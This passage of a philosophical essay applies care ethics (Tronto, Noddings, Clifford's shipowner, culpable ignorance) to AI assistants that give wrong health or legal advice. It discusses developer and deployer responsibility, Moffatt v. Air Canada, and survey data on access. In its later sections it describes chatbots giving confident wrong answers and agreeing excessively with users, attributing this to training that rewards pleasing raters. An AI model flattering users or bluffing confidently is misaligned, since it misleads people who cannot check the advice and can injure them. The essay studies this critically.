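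Suppose a man who cannot read asks a neighbour to read him a letter from the hospital. She can't find her glasses, so she guesses the date of his appointment, and he misses it. Miller says the carer's goal is to act so as to secure the needy person's agency. The neighbour has left him less able to run his own life, even though she was friendly. If we add Kant's principle about means, she also had a duty to look for her glasses, because she had a duty to pursue the end they served. This duty comes close to Tronto's requirement of competence, and it does not depend on the outcome.

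Miller's Kantian account still falls short of what Tronto wants. Miller says in a note that acts of caring do not always achieve their goal, so in her view a failed attempt can still be care. She also asks whether people are culpable for failing to recognise what someone needs. She finds Kant disappointing on this question and leaves it to moral judgement and perception, where she thinks care ethics has more to offer. Yet a good deal of incompetent help goes wrong because the carer misjudges what is needed. A Kantian can insist that carers make a real effort, but has much less to say about a carer who does so and is confidently mistaken.

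### Noddings on attention and effort

Noddings and Tronto both ask whether care has reached anyone, but Noddings's account of what the carer does is mainly about attention and motive. *The caring relation in teaching* (Noddings, 2012) describes a carer who first listens to understand what the other person is going through. She then tends to undergo "motivational displacement," meaning her energy begins to flow towards the other person's goals. She responds, and the other person completes the relation by showing that he has received the care, perhaps only by nodding.

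None of these steps requires the carer to meet the need. Noddings says that carers often cannot, because they lack the resources or disapprove of the request, and that they then aim to keep the relation going. She also doesn't think that someone must be at fault when care doesn't get through. In a passage Bennett quotes, she says this "does not necessarily signify a negligence on my part," because the other person may be paranoid, for example, and impossible to reach.

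The view that competence is only a means describes some kinds of care better than Tronto's account does. When a friend's husband has just died, a visitor has nothing to fix, but she can sit and listen. A visitor who brought an efficient plan for grieving would be worse company than one who had no idea what to say.

Even so, the visitor can listen badly, for instance by turning the conversation to her own divorce. Noddings warns that people are too quick to say "I know how you feel," and wants carers to ask questions until they understand the other person accurately. And many needs are not like grief. The bus driver, for example, wanted to know about a payment. His nephew listened and wanted to help, and his uncle thanked him. The uncle was still cold, although their relation seems to have had everything in Noddings's description of a caring one.

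Noddings writes in the same article that "Caring also implies competence," so she is not saying that attention and motive are enough. She is writing about teachers, who she thinks should know enough history, literature and philosophy to respond to whatever their pupils need. Her reason applies beyond schools, because it is hard to respond intelligently to a need one knows nothing about. Steyl (2019), in *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care*, quotes a stronger remark of hers, that "care theory is consequentialist." She meant that care theorists have to ask whether caring relations have come about, and she wanted some positive result for the person receiving care.

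Her remaining difference from Tronto is mostly about credit. In *Two Concepts of Caring* (1999), she holds that all efforts to establish caring relations have moral worth, and notes that we often give moral credit to conscientious teachers who work hard at what they assume their pupils need. But she adds that such efforts often go wrong, and that the pupils who most need a caring relation suffer most. Tronto could accept all of this, since the nephew may deserve credit for trying even though his uncle still doesn't get the payment.

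### The shipowner

A more familiar view is that a bad outcome is a moral matter only when someone should have known better. I might, through bad luck, serve a guest a stew containing something neither of us knew she was allergic to.

On this view, her illness would be only a misfortune. To criticize someone morally is to say that they should have acted differently, and in this case no one should have done anything differently.

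Someone can hold that competence is only a means without holding that good intentions are enough. An example in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), by the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford, shows the difference. A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it was not well built and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested that it may not be safe. An overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that doubting the builders is ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is sound. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

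Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. The shipowner's sincerity does not excuse him, because he had no right to the belief on the evidence he had. He came to it by stifling his doubts when he should have investigated them.

Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound and completes this voyage and many more safely. He says the owner is just as guilty, because his guilt depends on how he came by his belief, not on whether it was true. Tronto can welcome the first version, in which a sincere man is morally at fault, but the second counts against her because it makes the outcome irrelevant to the moral verdict.

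The Spectator replied to Clifford the same month, arguing that the shipowner's fault lay in his "tainted motive" and not in his credulity. It said that a man whom a rumour could ruin would be just as wrong to disbelieve it out of self-interest, and that either belief or disbelief might be noble with a better motive. It asked readers to imagine a friend of the owner who has absolute confidence and intends to sail in the ship himself.

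The friend is certainly the better man. But suppose he also assures a family of emigrants that the ship is safe, and they book their passage because of what he said. He has no better grounds for his confidence than the owner had, and the family will drown if the ship sinks. If other people are going to act on his advice, he needs to have inspected the hull, however generous his motive.

Clifford's two endings also show that the negligence view leaves out whether the passengers get the safe passage they need. Imagine another owner who has surveyors examine the whole ship, pays for every repair they recommend, and loses the ship to a flaw that no survey could have found. He is innocent, but his passengers die. The careless owner is guilty even in the ending where his passengers arrive safely. We decide whom to blame by looking at how each owner formed his belief, but whether the passengers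 got what they needed depends on what happened to the ship.

### How far back blame goes

Unlike the shipowner, who had warning signs, a person who gives bad help often has none at the time because they neglected to find something out much earlier. Holly Smith (1983) examined this problem, which philosophers call culpable ignorance.

Goodrich's *In Defense of Moderation* (2023) illustrates it with a case inspired by one of hers. Anne, a trainee lifeguard, slips out of a class for ten minutes to smoke, knowing she might miss something important. She misses the explanation that infants need a different form of CPR. Later, on duty at a pool, she pulls out a drowning infant and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, though the correct procedure would have saved it.

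Smith calls an act like the smoking break a "benighting act," because it leaves the person ignorant. The mistaken CPR is an "unwitting wrongful act." Anne is plainly to blame for the break. Smith describes three traditional positions on whether Anne is also to blame for the CPR. Conservatives hold that culpable ignorance is no excuse, moderates that it is a partial excuse, and liberals that it is a full one.

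Smith's argument supports the liberals. She holds that people are to blame for a wrongful act only if it arises from a bad set of desires and aversions. While Anne is giving CPR, she wants to save the infant, so she is to blame only for leaving the class. This implies that another trainee who slipped out with her but never met a drowning infant is just as much to blame.

Goodrich thinks Anne bears at least some blame for the failed rescue itself. He proposes that a person who does wrong is culpable unless they have an excuse. Good motives can be an excuse, but whether they excuse Anne depends on more than what was in her mind at the poolside. Her wish to save the infant may therefore excuse her only in part.

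The disagreement between Smith and Goodrich is entirely about blame. Both can say that the infant needed one kind of CPR and got another.

Tracing blame backwards is also a problem if it never occurred to Anne that she might miss anything. To blame her for the break, we would then need an earlier fault that explained her thoughtlessness, and perhaps another before that. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman concludes from this kind of reasoning that people are rarely to blame for wrongs they do unknowingly, because those wrongs seldom trace back to one done knowingly. If he is right, and only blameworthy failures matter morally, then incompetent care is rarely a moral matter.

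One reply is that people can be at fault for overlooking what was in front of them, even if they never knowingly took a risk. Steyl suggests something like this about Kittay's carer, who watered a plant with vinegar by mistake. A wise carer would remember that she had been cooking with vinegar and sniff the glass first. A less thoughtful carer is more responsible for the same dead plant. If neither had reason to suspect the glass, neither is at fault. Steyl counts all of these attempts as care because he thinks a theory that excludes failed attempts obscures the difference between innocent and culpable failures.

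Randall argues that we can absolve people of mistakes made in honest ignorance if they change their ways once they realise it, but that if they carry on as before, their ignorance is wilful and they deserve blame. He compares the early industrialists, who had no idea what their pollution would do to the climate, with people who knowingly go on producing large emissions today.

The rule is sensible, but it depends on the carer hearing about the mistake, and the bus driver's nephew never does. He could remain honestly ignorant for the rest of his life and give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks him.

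### What still divides the sides

Tronto and her opponents disagree about whether a failure of care that is nobody's fault makes any moral demand on anyone. They can agree that the nephew is not a bad man, that his uncle went cold, and that the nephew should have looked up the rules if he could easily have done so.

Suppose the nephew did look up the rules, but on an official website that was wrong in a way he could not have detected. On the negligence view, his uncle has had bad luck, and if the nephew later learns of the mistake, he has the same reason to help as anyone else who knows about it. Tronto can say that he has a further reason, because he took on the job of finding out and the job is still not done. So, on her view, he owes it to his uncle to explain the mistake and help him claim whatever he can for the months he missed.

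Goodrich mentions a walker who trips on an uneven pavement and splashes a passer-by with muddy water. The walker is not to blame, though she might apologise out of kindness. Kindness seems the right word between strangers but too weak for the nephew, because his uncle relied on him and he had agreed to help. Tronto's argument is stronger here, and it doesn't require blaming the nephew.

The sides also differ over who should look for failures that nobody has noticed. If only negligence matters, the nephew has no duty to check his answer until something gives him a reason to doubt it. If the unmet need matters in itself, taking on someone's care includes finding out whether the care worked, even when the person seems happy. That would be a lot to ask of a nephew who answers one question over tea, but it is much more reasonable for a helpline that answers the same question thousands of times.

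## Whether an AI assistant can fail at care, and who answers for it

A man takes ramipril and a water tablet for his blood pressure. He hurts his back and asks an AI assistant whether he can take ibuprofen. It replies that ibuprofen works well for back pain and that he should take it with food. Together the three drugs can damage the kidneys, and ten days later he is in hospital. A pharmacist who gave him that answer would have failed him, but it is less clear that anyone has failed him when the answer comes from software.

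Some writers judge the assistant's conduct by the norms of care, whatever goes on inside it. Others think software has no concern for anybody, so it can only malfunction. A third group attributes the failure to the organisations that build the assistant and offer it to the public.

### Judging the conduct and not the mind

In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, van Wynsberghe (2016) doubts that a robot can be a moral agent, but she thinks the appearance of moral agency is enough to call for ethical evaluation, especially when people put robots in charge of children or elderly relatives. She proposes comparing a caring practice before and after a robot joins it. The researcher first describes the practice as it is, including its shortcomings, and notes who does what and how far the practice shows Tronto's four qualities. The researcher then describes it again with the robot in place.

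Before AI assistants, the man with the bad back would have talked to a pharmacist, who would have asked what else he was taking. He can now get an answer from the assistant at midnight without queuing, but nobody asks about his other tablets. This is a loss of competence, whether or not the software has a mind.

Van Wynsberghe applies the method only when a practice responds to a need and the giver and receiver meet that need through reciprocal interaction. A robot barman fails the first condition because people want beer but don't need it. A robot that disinfects a factory fails the second because the air cannot intentionally communicate with it. A milking robot meets both, since the cow walks up to it to relieve her swollen udder. An AI assistant easily meets both when someone types a question about his back and answers its follow-up questions.

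The second condition is hard to apply consistently. In places van Wynsberghe requires intention from the giver as well as the receiver, which would seem to exclude the milking robot that she calls a care-giver. She also accepts that infants and people in comas cannot interact in the way she requires, though they plainly need care. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* quotes a looser definition of hers, which allows for "human and non-human" actors who together realise the values of care.

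Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, run a project called Civic AI that takes Tronto's demand for competence further. According to its guidance, a system that delivers broken care with good intentions "has failed morally, not just technically." Developers have to show that a system is competent in use, much as engineers inspect a bridge after it opens as well as before.

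The project's example is a bot that handles claims for aid after a flood. A new rule about medical receipts first runs for a week in "shadow mode," in which nobody acts on its decisions but staff can compare them with the existing ones. The rule then applies to a tenth of one class of claims, and staff withdraw it if appeals exceed 15%. If a document is unreadable, the bot passes the claim to a human caseworker instead of guessing.

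Appeals are a good way to detect mistakes in flood claims, because claimants know when the bot has refused them. They would not have helped the man with the bad back, who had no idea that anything was wrong with his answer. For advice, the shadow stage matters more, because pharmacists could mark the assistant's draft answers before any patient saw them.

Van Wynsberghe and Civic AI both assign the duties to people and do not blame the machine. Van Wynsberghe says her approach appeals to the ethics of designers, users and regulators, not of robots. Civic AI calls security flaws the moral responsibility of "those who build and deploy these systems." We can still judge by the norms of care that the man got bad care.

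### Whether software can only malfunction

Several care ethicists define care in a way that seems to exclude software. In *Moral Boundaries* (part of which reappeared in *Defining Care* as Tronto 2008), Tronto imagines someone who checks vital signs in a nursing home and thinks of it only as a job. This person does caring work but lacks the disposition that Tronto's stricter sense of "care" also requires. Noddings's carer sets her own motives aside, which requires her to have motives. *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care*, a review of research on nursing robots, summarises a similar argument from outside care ethics. Drawing on Alasdair MacIntyre's philosophy, Robson argues that robots cannot be moral agents however advanced they become, and therefore cannot care.

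*Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) focuses more on responsibility than on feeling. It describes the relation between a lonely user and a chatbot as "advisory intimacy without a subject." The user seems to be talking to someone who understands, but no single person or thing can answer for the advice as a human counsellor could.

Bertina and Shakeri argue that we can expect a counsellor who gives harmful advice to remember it and do better. A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so its promise not to repeat a mistake is empty. They add that the product around the model often does keep records, and that the model's behaviour reflects a long history of institutions' decisions about data and training. A company can find out about the ibuprofen answer and change what the next person reads, even if the model cannot resolve to improve.

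Bertina and Shakeri also draw on the responsibility gap, an idea the philosopher Andreas Matthias proposed for machines that learn. Nobody chose the particular words the man read. The engineers can point to the complexity of the model, the product team to the engineers, and the company to the user. Bertina and Shakeri call this mutual deflection. They grant that developers, providers and regulators remain in the background, and they do not say that nobody is responsible.

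The gap seems narrower than they suggest. A hospital doesn't choose its nurses' words either, yet we expect it to answer for whom it hires and how it supervises them. Similarly, a provider can lack control over each sentence its assistant produces and still have full control over whether to offer the service.

If software cannot care, it cannot be to blame for caring badly, but care may still have failed. Suppose the bored worker in Tronto's nursing home misreads a thermometer and a patient's infection goes untreated. By Tronto's stricter definition, the worker may not have been caring, but the patient still went without the care the home had undertaken to give. Similarly, if an AI assistant cannot undertake to answer the man's question about ibuprofen, the company that offered the assistant undertook to answer it.

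"Malfunction" is also an odd word for some of these errors. A kettle malfunctions when it stops doing what its makers designed it to do. According to Bertina and Shakeri, hallucination and excessive agreement with users follow from the way developers train models, first to predict likely text and then to please the people who rate the answers. Their view that models merely predict words is disputed, but this point doesn't depend on it. If a model trained to please gives a pleasing wrong answer, the training may have worked as intended, and we should question the developer's choice of what to reward.

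### The company in the administrators' place

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues argue in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) that a relationship between a user and an assistant always includes a third party, the developer. They recommend that developers make sure they are competent to meet the needs their technology addresses, for instance by working with experts, and otherwise not build it. This is a demanding standard for companies like Google, where five of the six authors worked.

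Manzini and colleagues' reason is that users can come to depend on an assistant. In one example, a visually impaired person does not sign up for a scheme that would help her get around the city, because her AI assistant already helps her do this. If the developer then drops the feature, she has neither form of help. They think the moral considerations behind professional duties plausibly extend to companies once people rely on their products for essential needs, though they do not claim that developers owe users everything a doctor owes a patient.

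Tronto's example of the mathematics teacher shows how this works for advice. The administrators assigned him a subject he did not know and could then report that the subject was covered. A company that releases an assistant for health questions is in roughly the same position as those administrators. It decides that the assistant will take these questions, and it can cite the launch as evidence that it is doing something about people's need for advice. It is also absent when the man reads about ibuprofen, so it can easily fall into what Tronto calls privileged irresponsibility.

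The company has less excuse for ignorance than the school. A head can judge a new teacher by qualifications and perhaps a trial lesson. A company can put thousands of questions to its assistant before anyone relies on it, including the ibuprofen question with and without the other tablets, and pay pharmacists to mark the replies. Unlike the school's administrators, who did not teach the teacher to bluff, a developer has trained its assistant and so shares responsibility for any tendency to bluff.

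The company also cannot easily plead a lack of resources. Tronto's school was underfunded and had to assign someone to teach the class, whereas the company chose whether and when to enter the field. But this difference also helps the company in one respect, because the school owed its pupils mathematics lessons before it assigned them a teacher, while no company owed the man an answer about ibuprofen until it offered him one. The company could have declined such questions without breaking a promise to him.

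The comparison is imperfect because people could reasonably blame the teacher if he bluffed. An assistant can print a warning if its developer has trained it to, but blaming the assistant would not help the man in hospital, so there is even less reason to blame only the assistant than to blame only the teacher.

This doesn't mean the company is to blame for every wrong answer. Suppose it tested the assistant thoroughly, had pharmacists check the results, and still missed a drug interaction that no reasonable test would have included. The company would then be like the owner who had every plank of his ship surveyed. On Tronto's view it would still owe the man an explanation and help, as the nephew owed his uncle, and it should correct the answer before somebody else asks.

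Responsibility is harder to assign when two companies are involved. A pharmacy chain might offer the assistant under its own name, using a model rented from a developer. The chain knows that many of its customers take several medicines, and the developer knows how often the model fails to ask about them. Each has half of the information needed to prevent the injury, and each may assume that the other has checked. The obvious remedy is for the developer to share its test results and for the chain to run its own tests on the questions its customers ask.

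Users may also bring an assistant needs that its developer did not plan for. Manzini and colleagues describe a young person who uses an AI tutor to learn coding and begins to confide in it, so the company that built the tutor now has a user who needs emotional support. A school can say that it never assigned a teacher to give medical advice, but a company whose assistant will discuss anything cannot quite say the same, particularly once it knows from its own data that people ask about their health.

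Competence can also decline after release. *Escaping the Benevolent Artificial Physician* (Doore and Yockey, 2024) illustrates this with a short story about an engineer, Zora Stein, who designs caring robots for a rehabilitation hospital so that patients can go home sooner. A larger corporation buys the hospital and alters the system to cut costs, and Zora and her wife end up as residents who cannot make their own decisions. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why a good design at launch does not permanently fulfil the duty. Doore and Yockey want monitoring and audits to continue as long as the system is in use.

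### What developers have promised

Developers have written standards much like Tronto's. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its model, Claude. Claude is meant to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and the constitution's list of professional standards includes "Knowing the limits of your expertise and handling them responsibly."

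OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, ranks the possible outcomes when the assistant may not know the answer. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On medical and legal matters, OpenAI wants the assistant to help people understand their situation while acknowledging its limits.

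The reply about ibuprofen is therefore the worst kind of outcome by OpenAI's own ranking. But these documents describe how a company wants its model to behave, without guaranteeing users that it will, and they set no error rate at which the company would stop taking health questions. They matter more for blame, because a company that has ranked confident wrong answers as the worst outcome cannot plausibly claim that it had not considered the danger.

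In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (July 2026), Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney criticised companies for taking over the vocabulary of care. One of their examples is Anthropic's wish for Claude to show genuine care for users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. They worry about "care-washing," in which such words make a product seem ethically sound while the company serves its own interests. They point out that a company gains when people keep using its assistant, although the caring thing is often to discourage them from doing so.

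They also worry that if people come to accept that technology can care, they may expect less of care and settle for a simulation of human company. Governments, in turn, may give human carers, most of them women and many already short of support, even fewer resources because AI seems cheaper. In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, Emmer De Albuquerque Green complains that technology companies are defining care before the people who give and receive it have had a say.

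The charge of care-washing is hard to prove because it is partly about motives, and the article does not trace any specific harm to a company's use of the word "care." The charge is also a little awkward coming from Oxford, because *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, extends care to relationships between humans and AI systems and among AI systems. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues say that such systems do not care in the human sense.

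The criticism is more convincing as a point about obligations. We can check for the kind of empty claim Tronto feared, without knowing anyone's motives, by asking what the company must do when its assistant's advice injures someone. If it does not have to do anything, it has assumed a carer's authority without the duties. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues accordingly call for minimum standards and enforceable accountability, and the Oxford institute is drafting standards for the use of AI in caregiving.

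### What the law has decided

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Its reply was that he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The actual policy, on another page of the airline's website, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

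Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It found negligent misrepresentation, because the chatbot's advice was wrong and Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

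The decision does not bind other courts, and it applies only partly to health advice. Air Canada was the authority on its own fares, so a customer could reasonably rely on its chatbot, whereas a developer can argue that users should have known it was not an authority on kidneys. The tribunal also did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer, because Moffatt was suing only the airline.

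California has since barred Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

Other laws restrict what companies may offer. Bertina and Shakeri note that several American states limit or prohibit therapy by AI without professional oversight. Illinois passed such a law in August 2025. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from presenting an AI system's health advice as if it came from a licensed professional. Like a rule against putting unqualified teachers in classrooms, these laws apply before anyone is hurt.

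Scott Winters's July 2026 suit against OpenAI raises the question of medical advice more directly. His negligence claim may depend on how the company tested or trained ChatGPT, but his strict liability claim does not depend on whether the company was careful. That makes the strict liability claim the closest thing in law to Tronto's view that someone can owe repair for a failure that is nobody's fault.

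It is uncertain whether strict liability covers a chatbot's words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's death after he had grown attached to a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed only as far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A wrong statement about blood clots could count as either a defect or an idea.

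### The user's share and the small print

The responsibility of the man with the bad back depends on what he typed. If he listed his tablets and the reply ignored them, he did everything anyone could ask. If he never mentioned them, he left out something vital, but he did not know it was vital, and a competent pharmacist would have asked. If the assistant did ask, and he couldn't be bothered to fetch the packets and replied that he took nothing else, much of the blame is his.

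It would be unfair to expect him to spot the error. Bertina and Shakeri cite research that treats algorithmic advice as a "credence good," a product whose quality the buyer cannot observe directly. People then judge it by surface features such as fluent language and a confident tone. In another study they describe, participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists, and rated ChatGPT's as more balanced, empathetic and helpful. These ratings measure how the advice came across to readers, so they would not pick up a missing question about ramipril.

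Companies try to shift some of the risk to users through their terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, warn users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Manzini and colleagues doubt that accepting such terms amounts to valid consent, which requires that a person has the capacity to decide, decides freely and knows the relevant facts. Many people do not read the terms, and nobody can foresee everything they will use a general-purpose assistant for when they first open it. The man may have accepted the terms two years before he hurt his back, when he wanted help with a wedding speech.

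The law also limits which liabilities a business can exclude through its terms. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot use a consumer contract to exclude its liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract with passengers too, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

Terms of use can sometimes settle who pays for an injury, but they cannot make bad advice good. Whether a warning shown when the user asks a question works any better is partly an empirical question. There is also something wrong with inviting people to bring their health questions to an assistant while telling them elsewhere not to rely on the answers. The tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada objected to much the same thing when it saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

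## The case that imperfect help is better than none

Comparing an AI assistant with a pharmacist assumes that the person asking could have talked to a pharmacist. The man with the bad back could have done so the next morning, but many people don't have that option. A woman without health insurance finds a lump in her armpit and can't afford an appointment. A tenant opens an eviction notice on a Friday evening and has to reply before the free advice centre reopens. An assistant may give either of them a wrong answer, but without an assistant they will probably guess, ask a relative or do nothing.

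The access argument is that we should judge an assistant against what its users would do without it. The physician Robert Wachter, in *ChatGPT Health*, asks whether the standard should be a good physician, a great one, perfection or no physician at all. He answers with a favourite line of Joe Biden's: "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative." Wachter discloses that he is pitching a documentary that OpenAI may support.

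Care ethicists cannot easily dismiss this argument, because their theory starts from needs, and the woman needs advice whether or not anyone is competent to give it. Holding assistants back until they match doctors would also harm people. Those people would be hard to identify, because someone who dies at home for lack of advice leaves no conversation that could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

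OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT gave good advice. Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, asked it about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision in one eye. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother went to hospital and has since recovered most of the sight in that eye. Companies tend to publicise their successes, so the story shows only that such rescues are possible.

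### Who asks, and what else they could do

The strength of this argument depends on how many users have nobody else to ask. OpenAI reports that seven in ten American health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and that more than 580,000 health messages a week come from "hospital deserts," places over half an hour's drive from a general hospital. OpenAI has an interest in these figures because it sells the product, and in the same document it urges American regulators not to require separate evidence for every disease before they allow medical AI for consumers.

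Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. Clinics that open from 8am to 5pm on weekdays are closed for 73% of the week, so much the same share of questions would come outside clinic hours if people asked at random times. OpenAI labels its state-by-state count of messages from hospital deserts as covering a sample month, but the count adds up to only about 555,000, so either the label is wrong or the weekly figure is about four times too high.

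Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant. They work for Microsoft, which benefits from evidence that people need its product. Questions about symptoms and emotional health made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night, though part of the rise may reflect people asking less about coursework and paperwork at those hours. About one in seven questions about symptoms or existing conditions concerned someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent.

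Surveys by organisations that don't sell assistants are more useful. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. These groups may overlap. Lack of a regular provider or an appointment was a reason for 38% of users under 30, and cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000.

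Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report similar results from a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among recent users, 14% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit and 16% because they could not reach a provider. West Health, the nonprofit that ran the survey with Gallup, adds that 27% did not want to pay, a weaker reason than being unable to. PBS reports that about four in ten wanted help outside business hours.

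The access argument therefore applies to perhaps one user in five, and more among the young and the poor. Most of the others seem to have a doctor. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health later saw a provider. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past month because of AI advice, the same share as had been unable to pay for one. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reproduces the question, which was about a provider "you otherwise would have seen," so for these people the alternative was a professional. Some of the visits may have been unnecessary, but the survey did not measure this.

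There is less evidence about law, but few of the chatbot users in the British survey of legal disputes relied on the chatbot alone.

Even people without a doctor usually have some alternative, such as a search engine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to use either an AI assistant or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. People with an assistant were no better at choosing the right level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

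So the access argument failed by its own standard for those assistants. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Wachter found that a newer version of ChatGPT, with access to his medical records, gave him much the same advice as two expert physicians had on a complicated problem. But he is a physician and knows which details matter, so we can't infer from his test how a frightened person without medical training would fare.

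### A thousand worried people

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people are worried about a symptom and 50 of them have an emergency. Without an assistant, 30 of the 50 would seek help and 20 would stay at home. If all 1,000 instead asked an assistant and followed its advice, the advice would be right for 40 of the 50.

If the assistant's errors are independent of people's own judgment, it is right for four fifths of each group. It sends 16 of the 20 to get help, but it wrongly reassures 6 of the 30 who would otherwise have gone. The number seeking help therefore rises from 30 to 40.

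A second assistant would make the same 10 errors but recognises 5 of them in time, 3 with people who would have sought help and 2 with people who would not have. It tells these five people that it cannot judge their case, so they use their own judgment. Three more people then seek help, for a total of 43, and the assistant wrongly reassures only 3 people who would have sought it.

| | Emergencies that reach help | Newly helped | Would have gone, but wrongly reassured |
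|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| First assistant | 40 | 16 | 6 |
| Second assistant | 43 | 16 | 3 |

A consequentialist counts the net gain. If all the emergencies are equally serious, the first assistant is better than none and the second is better still. A care ethicist can accept this and also ask what is owed to the 6 who had judged their own situation correctly before the assistant persuaded them they were wrong.

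The net gain doesn't depend on how many such people there are. If the first assistant made all 10 of its errors with people who would have stayed at home anyway, it would newly help 10 people and keep nobody from going. If it made all 10 with people who would otherwise have gone, it would newly help 20 and keep 10 from going. Either way, 40 people seek help instead of 30. A consequentialist who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer either pattern, although in the second, 10 people are worse off for having asked.

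Defenders of the assistant can reasonably reply that nobody knows who the 6 will be before anyone falls ill. Someone who can't predict how she would react to an emergency has a 60% chance of seeking help without the assistant and an 80% chance with it, so she has reason to want it available. This justifies offering the assistant to her, but not to her cautious sister, who always calls a doctor when in doubt and whose chance of seeking help would fall from 100% to 80%.

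The assistant could do harm overall in a more cautious population. If 45 of the 50 would have sought help unaided, it would prompt 4 of the other 5 to seek help but wrongly reassure 9 of the 45, so 5 fewer people would seek help. People without doctors are not the main users of assistants. KFF's June 2026 poll found that about three in ten adults used AI for health information at least monthly, with little variation by income. A company cannot justify its assistant to all of them by pointing to the one in five who had trouble getting care.

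What the company owes the 6 depends partly on whether it could have avoided the errors. If it could have built the second assistant but released the first, it is to blame for the 3 who stayed at home because of that choice. The harm to the other 3 may be nobody's fault, but on Tronto's view the company still owes them repair and has to look for them, since most will not know why they came to harm. Helping the 16 does not cancel this obligation, just as curing other patients does not cancel what a hospital owes a patient it has injured.

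### What to compare the assistant with

Whether the first assistant is competent depends on the standard. Suppose a panel of specialists would recognise 49 of the 50 emergencies and an ordinary family doctor would recognise 45. The assistant, which recognises 40, does worse than both but better than no help, since only 30 of the people would have sought care unaided.

Researchers usually mark an assistant's answers against those of experts. Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, complains that this compares AI with an idealised clinician instead of with the care patients actually receive. He says that nobody is as worried about the 70% of digital technologies in Britain's National Health Service that have no documented safety assurance, though he doesn't conclude that the health service should add more of them.

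His complaint is fair if the expert's score is the pass mark. But we still need the experts to tell us which 50 people have an emergency, so that we can count how many the assistant missed and how many an ordinary doctor would have missed.

The ordinary professional's performance is a more reasonable pass mark, and we already apply it to people who give advice for a living. Although Wachter wants to compare AI with the status quo, he also thinks regulators should assess patient-facing tools much as they license physicians, by looking at their training, results on standardised cases, biases and protection of privacy. The drawback is that a strict pass mark of 45 would keep the first assistant from the uninsured woman, who has no family doctor, even though we let a passer-by bandage a wound when a nurse would do it better.

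However, judging help against the user's real alternative is right for emergencies, when somebody has to do something, but wrong for a permanent service that, unlike a passer-by, advertises for patients. The standard is lowest where people have the least care. In a town with no doctor, almost any advice would pass, although mistakes there do more damage. Barnhart (2026), in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, points out that people with poor access to care also lack the trusted clinicians and well-funded services that could catch an assistant's errors. A patient with a good doctor may learn at her next appointment that the chatbot was wrong.

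This standard also leaves out 4 people in the example who would have stayed at home anyway and whom the assistant told to stay. They are no worse off than before, but they asked a service that had undertaken to advise them and their need went unmet, so care still failed. The assistant failed 10 people in total, 6 of whom would have done better without it.

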